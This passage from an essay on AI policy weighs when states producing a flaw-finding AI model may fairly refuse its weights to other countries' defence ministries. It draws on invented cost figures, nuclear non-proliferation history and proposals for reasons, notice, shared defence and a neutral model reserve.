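| All 100 states hold the weights | $50 million | $99 million | −$49 million |
| Only the two producers hold them | 0 | $2 million | −$2 million |
| The producers hold them and check the ministry's grid as a service | $40 million | $2 million | +$38 million |
| Every state except the ministry's holds an equivalent | 0 | $99 million | −$99 million |

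On these invented figures, the ministry is $47 million a year better off when nearly everyone is refused than when everyone has the weights, so it has a reason to accept the refusal. This holds as long as each extra holder costs it more than about $515,000 a year. In the third row, a service would leave it another $40 million better off. This argument therefore justifies the producers in keeping the weights to themselves, but not in refusing to help. In the last row, the model has spread anyway, and a refusal only leaves the ministry defenceless.

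In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Supplier countries then formed a group to tighten their export rules. Uranium enrichment is an even closer parallel to the flaw-finding model, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or, if they run for longer, material for a bomb. A country that wants electricity can buy the fuel without owning the centrifuges, just as the ministry can receive a list of flaws and repairs without owning the model.

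That leaves the fuel buyer dependent on its supplier. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, therefore keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A member that loses its supply for reasons other than price or a commercial dispute can buy from the reserve if it complies with its inspection agreement. The reserve holds enough to fuel one large reactor, so it mostly serves to reassure buyers that a political quarrel won't immediately shut their power stations.

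The promise of disarmament has worked less well. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s, but all five powers still have nuclear weapons more than fifty years later. Countries asked to forgo dangerous AI should therefore prefer immediate help to a promise without a date. They could ask the producer states to tell manufacturers, within a fixed time, about the flaws their models find, instead of keeping those flaws for their own spies. The producers' intelligence services would resist, perhaps successfully, but a government that refuses others the model because it might be used for attacks has weak grounds for objecting in principle to reporting the flaws.

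The comparison has limits. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they can weigh uranium. Small countries also have little to trade, because a state that could never afford to build a frontier model gives up nothing by promising not to. If fairness depended on bargaining power, these countries would get the least protection, although they often need the most. What they are owed should depend on their need and on the danger the producers create, even if they have nothing to offer in return.

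### What would make a refusal fair

The ministry can more easily accept a refusal if it knows the reason. If the supplier says the ministry's computers are too poorly protected to hold the weights, the ministry can improve them and apply again. If the supplier has mistaken it for another agency, the ministry can prove the mistake. Sometimes a supplier can't reveal everything, because the details might expose a spy or teach attackers how to avoid detection. It could still give the general reason and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance examine the rest. Giving a reason doesn't make a bad refusal fair, however. Wanting to weaken the ministry's country as a trading rival is an unacceptable reason, even if the supplier states it openly.

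Notice matters mainly to buyers who already have access. With a month's warning, the ministry could finish its most urgent checks and move to another model. A buyer planning an attack could also use that month, so a supplier with good evidence against a buyer should cut it off at once. Almost everyone who lost access in June did so without any public evidence against them. When the concern is the model rather than one buyer, the government could suspend access immediately but let the suspension lapse after two weeks unless it publishes grounds for renewal. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly recommend published criteria, prior consultation with allies, exceptions for defenders and some remedy for those who lose access.

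Shared defence does more for the people in the ministry's country than giving reasons or notice, because it reduces the harm that a refusal causes them. The supplier can search the ministry's software itself, or give the equipment's manufacturer early access and let the manufacturer send repairs to every customer. Both options require very little trust in the ministry. But a supplier that offers this help and then puts the ministry at the end of a three-year queue has in practice refused it. Someone must also pay the engineers who install the repairs, and a rich supplier state that has made attacks cheaper has a good reason to contribute.

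Guaranteed access is harder to justify. A supplier can reasonably offer, at most, a contract that lists the grounds for withdrawing access. The ministry may doubt even that contract, because a later government could override it, as the American government did in June.

A reserve like the one in Kazakhstan could reduce that doubt. An international body could run a somewhat older model in a neutral country, for defenders who lose access through no fault of their own. Attackers would gain little from stealing the model, because they could already use a free one that was as capable. The reserve would let the ministry's engineers keep working while the governments argued, though the ministry would still be less well defended than a country with the newest model.

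A ministry whose government has seized part of a neighbouring country can expect less. It should still hear the reason for the refusal, which its government could remove by withdrawing its army. The ministry has no claim to the weights or to guaranteed access. But the supplier should not ask a manufacturer sending out a repair for hospital equipment to exclude hospitals in the ministry's country.
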